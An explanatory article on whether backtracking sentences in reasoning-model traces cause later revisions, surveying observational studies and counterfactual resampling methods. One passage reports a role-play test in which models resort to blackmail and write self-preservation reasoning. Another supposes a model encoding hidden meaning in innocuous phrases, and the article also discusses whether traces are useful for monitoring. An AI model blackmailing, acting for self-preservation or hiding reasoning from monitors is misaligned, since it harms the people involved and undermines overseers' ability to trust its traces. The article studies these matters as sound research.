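# Do backtracking sentences drive later reasoning? Counterfactual resampling and other causal tests

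## Backtracking sentences and the question of what they cause

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words, and the model usually changes course partway through, writing something like "Wait, I made a mistake" and then trying a different approach. A backtracking sentence is one that announces an error or a doubt, or abandons an earlier step. Such sentences became well known in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in the training of its R1 models, during which "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent.

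When a model writes "wait" and then corrects itself, the sentence may have caused the correction, or the model might have changed course anyway. A person who wrote the same words would usually mean that they had found a mistake and were going back because of it. But a language model has learned from a great deal of text in which "wait" comes just before a correction, and it could reproduce that pattern even if the word has no effect on what follows.

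### How a trace comes about

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the computation runs again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole trace x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product:

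P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the tokens before it and on random sampling, so a model given the same prompt again may write "Wait" somewhere else or not at all.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a language model generating text to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They must work out again anything they didn't write down. Similarly, a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to the next token, are a function of the text so far. Practical systems cache some of these activations to save time, but everything in the cache could be recomputed from the text.

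Once written, a backtracking sentence becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can always change what follows. Whether it does has to be tested. In counterfactual resampling, the experimenter swaps the sentence for another that the model could have written and generates the rest of the trace many times. The activations over the prefix, meaning the prompt and the trace before that sentence, are the same whichever sentence comes next. If the continuations differ systematically with the sentence, the difference must therefore be due to the sentence.

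Models mostly inherit the wording of backtracking sentences from their training text. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning (here, training that rewards correct final answers) directly to a model that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word in 13 of 14 models that had lacked it. Such fine-tuning can also make backtracking much rarer. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that backtracked in every trace on their chemistry task. After training on another model's traces, only 11% of which contained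 a backtracking phrase, it backtracked in 13% of its own. A model can evidently reason well without the word, but the word could still affect the reasoning of a model that has learned to use it.

### Interruption, diagnosis and revision

Suppose the problem is this: pens come in boxes of 12, Mira buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pens, and the model must say how many she has left. An invented trace might go:

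> Seven boxes of 12 make 74 pens. She gives away 15, so 74 − 15 = 59. Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication. 7 × 12 = 84. Then 84 − 15 = 69, so Mira has 69 pens left.

"Wait" is the interruption, which breaks off the current line of reasoning without indicating what is wrong. "I made a mistake in the multiplication" is the stated diagnosis, and the new product and new answer are the revision. A model can also revise without announcing it, for example by writing 74 and then using 84 two lines later.

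In real traces these parts can lie a long way from one another. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied traces that averaged 144 sentences. In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar walk through one in which the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. The decision to recheck came at sentence 12 and a new method at sentence 13, but the discrepancy with 20 surfaced only at sentence 43, and the explanation at sentence 66: a leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero in front does not count. The model had changed its method more than fifty sentences before it wrote a diagnosis. (The categories in that study do not isolate backtracking, incidentally. Its "uncertainty management" class also takes in confusion and re-evaluation, which is worth remembering when averages over the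 class come up.)

A model can also flag a conflict without effectively revising its reasoning. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 picture puzzles. Depending on the model, 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces that explicitly flagged a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. A revision counted as effective only if it improved the reasoning and survived into later steps, so these percentages include traces with revisions that failed this test as well as traces with no revision.

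Researchers can easily induce corrections that the model doesn't announce, but have rarely found them in natural traces. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic error in the trace. On grade-school problems, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family then gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error uncorrected in the trace. Without planted errors, a wrong trace was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for silently corrected mistakes in natural traces and found them only where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

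### Three causal accounts

Three arrangements of cause and effect would all produce the trace about Mira's pens.

On the simplest account, the trigger account, the backtracking sentence itself causes the revision. In this example, it holds that nothing in the model's processing of the prefix had marked 74 as wrong. The model wrote "Wait" because such words often appear at similar points in its training text, or because random sampling happened to select it. The words then led to a second multiplication, which gave the correct answer.

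On the common-cause account, while processing the prefix, the model enters an internal state that marks the product as doubtful. That state makes "Wait" likely and, separately, makes the revision to 84 likely. The sentence itself has no effect on the revision.

The relay account arranges the same items in a chain: state → sentence → revision. The state makes the sentence more likely, and the sentence, now part of the input, passes the state's effect on to later steps. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes generation in these terms. Each generated token feeds into the next hidden states, so outputs and internal states are coupled over time.

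*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) draws similar diagrams for whole responses. It distinguishes a chain, in which the instruction affects the answer only through the written reasoning, from a common cause, in which the instruction produces the reasoning and the answer separately. It also describes a "full connection", in which both paths are open, and argues that left-to-right language models generally mimic this structure. The full connection presumably applies to single sentences too. The prefix stays in the context after the model has written "Wait", so a state computed from the prefix can affect the revision both through that sentence and independently of it. The pure chain and the pure common cause are then limiting cases, and experiments need to measure how much of the effect takes each path.

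The experimenter replaces the backtracking sentence with an ordinary one and has the model regenerate everything after it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines the counterfactual answer for an altered step in the same way. Keeping the old continuation would give the model the number 84. If the trigger account is right, revisions should become much rarer and the model should usually finish with 59. If the common-cause account is right, revisions should be as common as before, though perhaps unannounced, because the prefix still contains the faulty product and the model computes the same state from it.

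The relay account also predicts fewer revisions, but the state remains after the sentence is removed and may well produce another doubt a few sentences later, with the same effect. An experimenter who removes the sentence once and sees no change therefore cannot tell whether it had no effect or was replaced. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a resilience score, which counts how many removals it takes before a sentence's content stops reappearing.

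A fall in revisions would not distinguish the trigger account from the relay account, since both predict it. The two differ on why the sentence appears at all, and here the evidence leans against a pure trigger. Kou and colleagues gave a reinforcement-trained version of the open model OLMo-3 matched prefixes with and without a planted arithmetic error. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 73.7% of the faulty prefixes and 25.4% of the sound ones. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues report that backtracking occurs almost only in responses where activation readouts show a large shift in the answer the model favours. However, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that intervening on an internal error signal repaired few errors. Some internal state seems to lie behind many of these sentences, but the common-cause and relay accounts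 both predict that, and only an intervention on the sentence can separate them.

A sentence with no effect on later reasoning may still be useful to a reader. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) distinguish text that constrains the answer from text that reflects the model's internal computation, and they test only whether text constrains the answer. They also hold that monitoring a trace is informative only if the trace causally shapes the output, which seems too strong. A barometer is informative even though it doesn't cause the weather, and on the common-cause account, "Wait" would similarly be a decent sign that a state of doubt had formed.

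### Influence, usefulness and truth

Discussions of "aha moments" tend to merge three questions: whether a backtracking sentence changes later steps, whether that change improves accuracy, and whether the sentence correctly diagnoses an error.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make the difference between influence and usefulness exact. They generate many continuations from a prefix and score each 1 or 0. The effect of a step is

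A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected score from the prefix s, and Q(s, a) the expected score once the step a has joined it. Everything depends on what earns the 1. If a correct answer earns it, A measures usefulness. If it goes to any answer that matches the one the original trace reached, A measures influence on what the model actually did. In a trace that ends wrongly, a step can do a great deal to bring about the final answer and be harmful for exactly that reason.

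The paper's opening example comes from a geometry problem. A vague self-check about the problem setup did not change the chance of reaching the trace's final answer, which was correct. A later one, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences look equally important to a reader. The second may have had more effect because it was more specific, or because it came 85 steps later and followed a different prefix. A single pair picked for illustration cannot separate wording from timing.

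It is hard to tell from reasoning traces whether backtracking is useful. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million traces and found a change of strategy in about 6.3% of them, typically alongside lower accuracy. The changes may not have caused the lower accuracy, since a model may change course more often on problems it is already failing. Aneesh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same problems under different instructions. Asking their model to consider alternatives raised the rate of backtracking phrases about 2.4-fold but did not improve accuracy. However, doubts that a model writes on request may not have the same effect as those it writes unprompted.

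The truth of a backtracking sentence doesn't determine its effect on later reasoning. In the pens example, the model might have written "Wait, I made a mistake in the subtraction." That is false, because 74 − 15 is 59. But a model that sets out to redo the subtraction may start over, recompute 7 × 12 as 84 and reach 69, so a false diagnosis causes a good revision. A correct diagnosis that blames the multiplication has no effect if the model would have checked every line anyway, or if it still answers 59. And if the product had been 84 from the start, the same words could have led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

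A diagnosis can also be true or false as an explanation of why the model changed course. Researchers call such an explanation faithful when it matches the process that actually produced the change. Macar and colleagues give an example from outside mathematics, a role-play test in which models resort to blackmail and write sentences about preserving themselves. This stated motive had very little effect on the models' final decisions. Eliminating those sentences shifted the distribution of decisions by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no difference.

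A computation can also depend on text that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on) but adds ten to each number when writing it down and subtracts ten when reading it back. The program works correctly even though every number it writes is wrong. They suggest that a model might likewise use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something else. Their example is not evidence that any particular model does this. But because a model could do this, showing that a sentence affects later reasoning isn't enough to show that its English meaning is the reason.

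### Why the experiments use open-weight models

To test any of this, an experimenter must cut a trace at a chosen sentence, alter it, and have the model continue from the altered text. Some tests also require reading or changing activations. Experimenters can do all of this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run.

The leading commercial models mostly do not show users their raw reasoning text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, users of its Claude models see a summary of the reasoning, never the raw chain of thought. An Anthropic support page adds that the service returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks and, for some accounts, gives an error if the user has modified the material before an earlier block. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users get reasoning tokens only in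 summarized form. Causal tests such as resampling cannot use a summary, because it is not the text from which the model continued. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* offers their raw traces for analysis and safety research.

Researchers therefore usually study open models, often small ones. Bogdan and colleagues worked mainly with a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, while Macar and colleagues used models up to the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. Neither is close to the strongest systems of late 2026. The researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* all granted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest products. Training governs how readily a model writes "wait" and how closely the word tracks real errors,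 so how much of the effect of backtracking passes through the sentence itself could well differ between models.

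## Observation: how often backtracking comes with a changed or better answer

The easiest way to study backtracking is to observe reasoning traces without changing them. Researchers collect many traces, mark where the model changes course, and check the answers. They learn how often backtracking comes with a changed or better answer, but not why.

### Traces that change course are usually less accurate

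D'Aliberti and Ribeiro examined a million traces, mostly from small models that they had trained themselves, saving copies (checkpoints) along the way. The models worked on competition mathematics from the MATH-500 benchmark, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles. The researchers counted a trace as containing a shift only if it had a phrase such as "wait" or "this fails because" and OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that the plan had materially changed. They counted doubtful cases as no shift. On 20 traces that people also labelled, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 18 times.

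For the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.6% of the traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.4% of the others. Much of this gap comes from the mix of tasks. Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the shifted traces, and the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift. If the unshifted traces had contained the same mix of tasks, only about 5.2% of them would have been right.

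The results also differ by task. In mathematics, shifted traces were right 14.4% of the time and the others 32.7%. In crosswords, shifted traces did better, at 20.1% against 9.6%, although only 1.2% of crossword traces contained a shift. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then compared traces on the same problem, using a regression with a separate baseline for each problem. The penalty in mathematics shrank from about 18 points to 8.3, and for the larger Qwen2.5-7B from about 38 points to 8.3. The crossword advantage shrank to 3.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. So more than half of the apparent harm in mathematics seems to reflect which problems the model was working on.

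The paper also looked for "aha moments", defined strictly as cases where the model had failed a problem at earlier checkpoints, with few shifts, but traces with a shift now did better than average. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, between 0.45% and 2.80% of problem-checkpoint pairs qualified, depending on the thresholds.

The overall rate of 6.3% isn't a reliable guide to how often reasoning models typically backtrack, because the mathematics prompt capped the output at 750 tokens and the judge saw at most the first 4,096 characters of a trace. Models that write longer traces backtrack far more.

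### Early repairs and late clusters

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, or 6,000 in total. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, then labelled every line and gave it a backtracking score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is low for a small recheck and high when the model abandons an approach outright. A burst is a run of two or more backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before.

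The figures below are for the 2024 problems. The ranges cover cut-offs of 20 to 40 on the backtracking score.

| | Traces with a right answer | Traces with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one backtrack | 93.0–95.8% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4.0–5.0% | 21.3–24.7% |
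| Bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |

Nearly every trace backtracks, so a single backtrack is a weak predictor of whether the answer will be right. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are often compatible with success, while backtracks that persist and cluster late are a sign of unstable reasoning. They found more bursts in wrong traces than in right ones in all 11 further model-dataset pairings they checked. The difference was small on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 bursts in right traces and 1.05 in wrong ones.

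Wrong traces are more than two and a half times as long as successful ones, and both groups have roughly one burst per 3,000 words, so the difference in the number of bursts mostly reflects length. Length doesn't explain the late clustering in the same way, because the comparison is between equal fractions of each trace. But a model that has settled on an answer tends to spend its last lines writing it up, which leaves little to retract, while a model that never settles is still searching when it stops. The late backtracks could therefore be a symptom of not having settled on an answer. Similarly, the first backtrack may come sooner in successful traces because an easier problem yields something to check sooner.

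### After the first answer

A trace can change course many times without changing its answer. In the pens example from the previous section, "Wait" comes after the first candidate answer, 59. In October 2025, another group studied this kind of backtracking in eight reasoning models on 1,318 problems from five mathematics datasets. They used a language model to find every line that proposed a candidate answer, and counted all the text after the first candidate as reflection.

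The models gave between 2.5 and 9.3 candidate answers per trace on average, depending on the model and dataset, and the later ones mostly repeated the first. Averaged over the datasets, the final answer was only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first. Qwen3-8B had the largest gain, from 81.2% to 84.7%, and generated about 3,300 tokens per trace after its first answer. Stopping it at that answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

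These are net gains, in which right answers that the model spoiled cancel out wrong ones that it fixed. They are also small partly because there was little to fix. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%, so on balance it repaired two-thirds of its errors. On AIME 2024, where the first answer was wrong more often, the gain was from 81.7% to 82.1%, which is almost nothing. Reflection can be overwhelmingly confirmatory and still catch most of the mistakes on an easy dataset. (Some of those catches may be spurious, however. In a check by human annotators, about 6% of the candidates were in the wrong place or the wrong form, and an intermediate result that passes for a first answer will look like an error that the model later corrected.)

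The group also fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on DeepSeek-R1 traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest traces were 3.8 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 2.65 of those points came from better first answers and 1.15 from reflection.

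In a second experiment, they varied the share of training problems whose example trace contained a successful correction, from none to all. Final accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points, and at every share, a wrong candidate was followed by a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it added 4.6 points to first-answer accuracy and 0.3 points through reflection. Traces with a lot of reflection seem to be good training material for reasons other than teaching a model to correct itself. These experiments establish the causal effect of the training data, but they don't measure how a given sentence affects the rest of its own trace.

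### Hard problems produce both backtracking and errors

Difficulty is a confounder because it makes a model more likely both to backtrack and to fail. In the invented figures below, backtracking improves accuracy at every level of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Traces with backtracking | Right | Traces without | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Medium | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |
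| Hard | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| All | 1,500 | 575 (38%) | 1,500 | 1,070 (71%) |

If the difference within each row above the bottom one is a real effect, a model that backtracked in every trace would get 58% of the problems right, and one that never backtracked would get 50%. The bottom row makes backtracking look very harmful because most backtracking happens on problems that the model usually fails.

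This is Simpson's paradox, where a trend across groups disappears or reverses within each group. It also occurs in real reasoning data. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared how confident models were in their answers with how much those answers depended on the written reasoning. The two had a correlation of −0.97 across languages but −0.01 within each language.

Difficulty can produce a correlation even when backtracking does nothing. Let b(d) be the share of traces that backtrack at difficulty d, and p(d) the share that end correctly. If the two are unrelated among problems of equal difficulty, then

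P(backtracks | correct) − P(backtracks) = Cov(b(D), p(D)) / P(correct)

where D is the difficulty of a randomly chosen problem. The covariance is negative whenever backtracking rises with difficulty and accuracy falls. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives an equation of this form for a neighbouring problem, in which researchers keep only the traces with correct answers and so end up with the easier questions.

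Suppose that backtracking occurs in 10%, 50% and 90% of traces at three equally common difficulty levels, and that accuracy at those levels is 90%, 50% and 10% whether or not the model backtracks. The covariance between the backtracking rate and accuracy is about −0.107. Dividing it by the overall accuracy of 0.5 gives about −0.21, which is the difference between the backtracking rate among correct traces (29%) and the rate among all traces (50%). A comparison of right and wrong traces, like the one on AIME problems, would therefore show a large gap even though backtracking had no effect on accuracy.

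The raw correlation can also be positive. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that reasons in its activations and writes no trace. Backtracking here means that the model's favoured answer settles on one option and later switches permanently to another. Accuracy was 34% higher on instances with such a switch, and the paper concludes that revising makes the model more accurate. This conclusion has the same weakness as the pessimistic ones, since the instances with a switch may have differed from the rest in other ways.

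Comparing traces on the same question removes the differences between questions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* for ten models, with 16 traces per question. They measured the share of each trace that rechecks, restates or undoes earlier material, a broader category than backtracking. They then subtracted the question's average from both that share and the accuracy. In most of the models, traces with more of this material were still less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics, and results on easier questions were mixed. So question difficulty doesn't fully explain the negative correlation.

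But traces on the same question also differ in how well they have gone so far. For example, one may compute 7 × 12 correctly while another writes 74 and needs to correct it. Suppose one trace in five contained such an error, and the model wrote "wait" at the rates Kou and colleagues measured after faulty and sound prefixes. Then 42% of the traces with "wait" would contain the error, compared with 8% of those without. The traces with "wait" would probably do worse even if every "wait" improved the model's chances. To separate the effect of "wait" from that of earlier errors, a comparison has to hold the whole prefix fixed, but a collection of finished traces rarely contains two that are identical up to the backtracking sentence.

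### A second pass with an added doubt

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did intervene in one experiment. After a first pass at each problem, they ran the model again under the same settings with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. In this model and on these problems, spontaneous shifts went with lower accuracy, yet prompting the model to reconsider raised it.

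The 8.41-point gain is the average over all 320,000 pairs of passes, regardless of the model's uncertainty. The split by uncertainty comes from a larger set of 464,000 pairs, where the average gain was 7.7 points. Uncertainty was measured by the entropy of the first pass, which is how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy and by 5.8 points in the rest.

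The evidence is mixed on whether doubt helps most when the model is unsure. High-entropy passes are partly just unlucky ones, and a plain second attempt would tend to do better on those too. In a regression that controlled for the problem and whether the first pass was right, entropy hardly predicted success on the second (an odds ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no relation). But a smaller test at the final checkpoint, with three wordings of the cue, found a clear relation, with odds ratios of 2.2 to 2.5.

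The effect of the cue itself is also uncertain. The study compared the cued second pass with the first pass, not with a second pass that carried a neutral sentence, so some of the gain may come from trying again or from the instruction to work step by step. Not every model improved. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on mathematics, but Llama 3.1-8B got worse by 4.2. As with the doubts that Aneesh and colleagues requested, the result may not apply to a "wait" that the model writes unprompted.

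## How resampling measures a sentence's effect

In resampling, the experimenter has the model continue from the same trace prefix many times and records the final answers.

### Token-level resampling

The sentence-level method grew out of work on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's answer can depend on a single sampled token. They used GPT-3.5, an older model that writes out its steps when prompted. For each question, they generated one response, the base path, by always taking the most probable token. At each position in the base path, they tried each token to which the model had given at least 5% probability and had the model finish the response 30 times from there. A second model extracted the final answers.

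This gives a distribution of answers o(t, w) for each position t and each token w that could stand there. Averaging over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives the distribution at that position:

o(t) = Σ P(w | text before t) × o(t, w), summed over w

An abrupt change in o(t) marks a forking token. In one example, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until token 34, where the base path continued with "Mia". From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. Some forking tokens look trivial, such as an opening parenthesis.

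Bigelow and colleagues applied a statistical test for abrupt changes to 30 responses from each of seven tasks. The test detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, and none on a coin-flip task. They also estimated the probability that a response would finish without sampling any token that would have greatly shifted the answers. The average probability ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks.

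A single token is an awkward unit for studying backtracking, because a model that samples "So" instead of "Wait" can still write "So wait, that's wrong." Sentences come closer to complete steps of reasoning. There are also fewer of them, so resampling at each one takes less computation. The token-level analysis used about a million tokens per response, and reasoning models' traces are much longer than GPT-3.5's answers.

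### The procedure for a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues apply the same idea to a sentence S in a reasoning trace:

1. Fix the prefix up to S.
2. Add S to the prefix and have the model finish the trace 100 times.
3. Have the model finish the trace another 100 times from the prefix alone. Each of these rollouts begins with a new sentence T in place of S.
4. From the second batch, keep only the rollouts in which T differs enough in meaning from S.
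5. Compare the final answers in the two batches.

Testing every sentence in a trace requires only one batch of rollouts per position, because the rollouts that start just after one sentence also start just before the next. The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because if a model always reaches the same answer, no sentence can appear to change it.

The comparison uses the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers a, it is

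D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over a

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order matters, since D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) usually differ. Let A be the final answer of a rollout that contains S, and A′ the final answer of one in which the model wrote T instead. Bogdan and colleagues define two scores:

resampling importance = D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) )

counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

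The sign ≉ means "not similar to" and stands for the filter in step 4. The filter uses a small language model to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. Bogdan and colleagues count T as different from S when the similarity is below 0.8, the median over all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data.

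Without the filter, the second batch includes rollouts in which the model simply wrote S again in other words. Suppose that it does so with probability p, and that sentences with the same meaning have the same effect. If a share Q of rollouts are right after S, and a share Q′ after a sentence with a different meaning, then the share that are right from the prefix alone is

V = pQ + (1 − p)Q′

and the apparent effect of S is

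Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − Q′)

If the model would write some version of S nine times in ten (p = 0.9), a true difference of 35 percentage points shrinks to 3.5. The KL score shrinks at least as much, because on the same assumption resampling importance is at most (1 − p) times counterfactual importance. By this calculation, the unfiltered score underestimates the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overestimate it.

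Q − V is what Du and colleagues call advantage, introduced in the first section. They consider the shrinkage desirable. In their example, a model evaluating a logical expression must first work out a sub-expression, and it reaches the right answer from any point in its trace. That step is necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model was always going to write it. This makes sense for measuring how much a step changed the trace's expected outcome. Q − Q′ is the better comparison for testing whether a backtracking sentence causes a revision, because a sentence the model was always going to write can still be necessary for that revision.

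The same rollouts can show whether S affects a particular later sentence F:

importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | T in place of S, T ≉ S)

F "appears" if some sentence in the rollout has a similarity to it above 0.8. This score runs from −1 to 1 and has a direction. One of Bogdan and colleagues' problems asks how often the digits 4 and 8 occur in a book's page numbers. The model's plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a later "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39, while a subtotal of the 4s lowered the chance of a particular recheck by 0.22. (Their pseudocode leaves out the condition T ≉ S, so scores computed exactly as it describes would tend to be closer to zero than the formula implies.)

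For backtracking, F could be the revision itself. In the pens example, an experimenter could set S to "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication" and F to "7 × 12 = 84", then measure how much S raises the chance of F. But matching by embedding would miss some revisions, because two revisions can have the same effect and share few words.

### Why the comparison resembles a randomized experiment

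In a clinical trial, chance decides which patients receive the drug, so the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment. Resampling also assigns sentences by chance, through the random draw of tokens. The prefix fixes the model's probabilities for the next sentence, and chance alone then determines whether the model writes "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication" or "So she has 59 pens left." The difficulty of the problem, any earlier error and any internal state of doubt are the same in both batches, so they can't confound the comparison.

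Causal theory expresses this as

P(answer | prefix, S) = P(answer | prefix, do(S))

The probability of an answer is the same whether the model writes S itself or the experimenter inserts it, which is written do(S). This is because the model computes each later token from the text so far, and the text is the same in both cases.

The filter on T doesn't undo the randomization. T is the treatment the second batch receives, so choosing which replacements to keep only defines what the experimenter compares S with. This reasoning doesn't apply to a filter on anything that happens later in the rollout, as the next part explains.

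The second batch receives a mixture of sentences rather than a standard placebo, each in proportion to how readily the model writes it at that point. The result is therefore the effect of S relative to whatever the model would otherwise have written. This matters for backtracking because when Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences in their "uncertainty management" class, which includes backtracking, the model usually wrote another sentence of the same class. If "Hmm, maybe I misread the question" replaces "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication", both batches contain a doubt. A low score would then show that the two doubts have similar effects, but not how much expressing any doubt matters. To measure that, an experimenter has to keep only replacements that express no doubt.

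The result also applies to only one prefix. The same "Wait" might turn a wrong answer into a right one in one trace and have no effect in another, so a general claim about backtracking requires testing many prefixes.

Resampling estimates the total effect of S. The model regenerates everything after S, so the score includes every route by which S can change the answer. "Wait" might lead to "let me redo the multiplication", which leads to 84 and then to 69, and the whole chain counts towards the effect of "Wait". *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes resampling as less local than other methods for this reason. Bogdan and colleagues accept that it has limited precision for mapping direct links between sentences. To map those, they block the model's attention to one sentence and measure the change in each later one. The total effect is more relevant to whether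 backtracking drives later reasoning, because a doubt that works by prompting a recalculation has still caused the revision.

A total effect doesn't show which part of the sentence matters. Replacing "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication" removes the interruption, the admission of error, the diagnosis and the mention of multiplication all at once, any of which might affect the next step. Separating their effects requires replacements that differ from the original sentence in only one respect.

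### When the doubt comes back

As the first section noted, a doubt that the experimenter removes once may return a few sentences later and hide the effect of the removal. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the content again each time it returns. Their resilience algorithm runs as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before S and have the model write a new continuation.
2. In that continuation, find the sentence most similar to S.
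3. If its similarity is above a threshold, add one to the count, cut the trace just before that sentence, and have the model continue again from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or when the count reaches a preset maximum.

The final count is the resilience score. A score of 0 means the content did not return after the first removal, and a score of 3 means it returned three times, so the experimenter had to remove it four times. The threshold is again a median similarity, computed with a different embedding model from the one Bogdan and colleagues used.

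Resilience measures how persistent an idea is, but not how much it matters. A model might keep returning to a remark that never affects its answer. To measure the effect of content that is fully absent, Macar and colleagues define a score called Counterfactual++:

importance++ = D( p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

Here i is the position of S, and T_j is the sentence at position j in the new continuation. Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only the first new sentence to differ from S, while counterfactual++ requires every new sentence to differ. Counterfactual++ therefore uses only rollouts in which the content of S never reappears.

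An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose all 100 replacements for the backtracking sentence about Mira's pens pass the filter. In 60 of the resulting rollouts, the model later writes a similar doubt and tries to correct itself, not always successfully. In the other 40, it never writes such a doubt or tries to correct itself.

| Rollouts | Number | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
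| With the sentence | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Without the sentence | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| Without it, and the model corrects itself later | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Without it, and the model never corrects itself | 40 | 3 (7.5%) |

Counting all wrong answers as one outcome, counterfactual importance compares 45% with 80%:

0.45 ln(0.45/0.80) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.20) ≈ 0.30 nats

Using only the 40 rollouts without a later correction, the comparison is between 7.5% and 80%:

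0.075 ln(0.075/0.80) + 0.925 ln(0.925/0.20) ≈ 1.24 nats

Randomization makes the 100 rollouts without the sentence comparable with the 100 that contain it, but it doesn't do the same for a subset that depends on later events. The 40 rollouts were selected based on something that happened after the intervention, so the second figure can't be read as the effect of the doubt with the model's later corrections removed.

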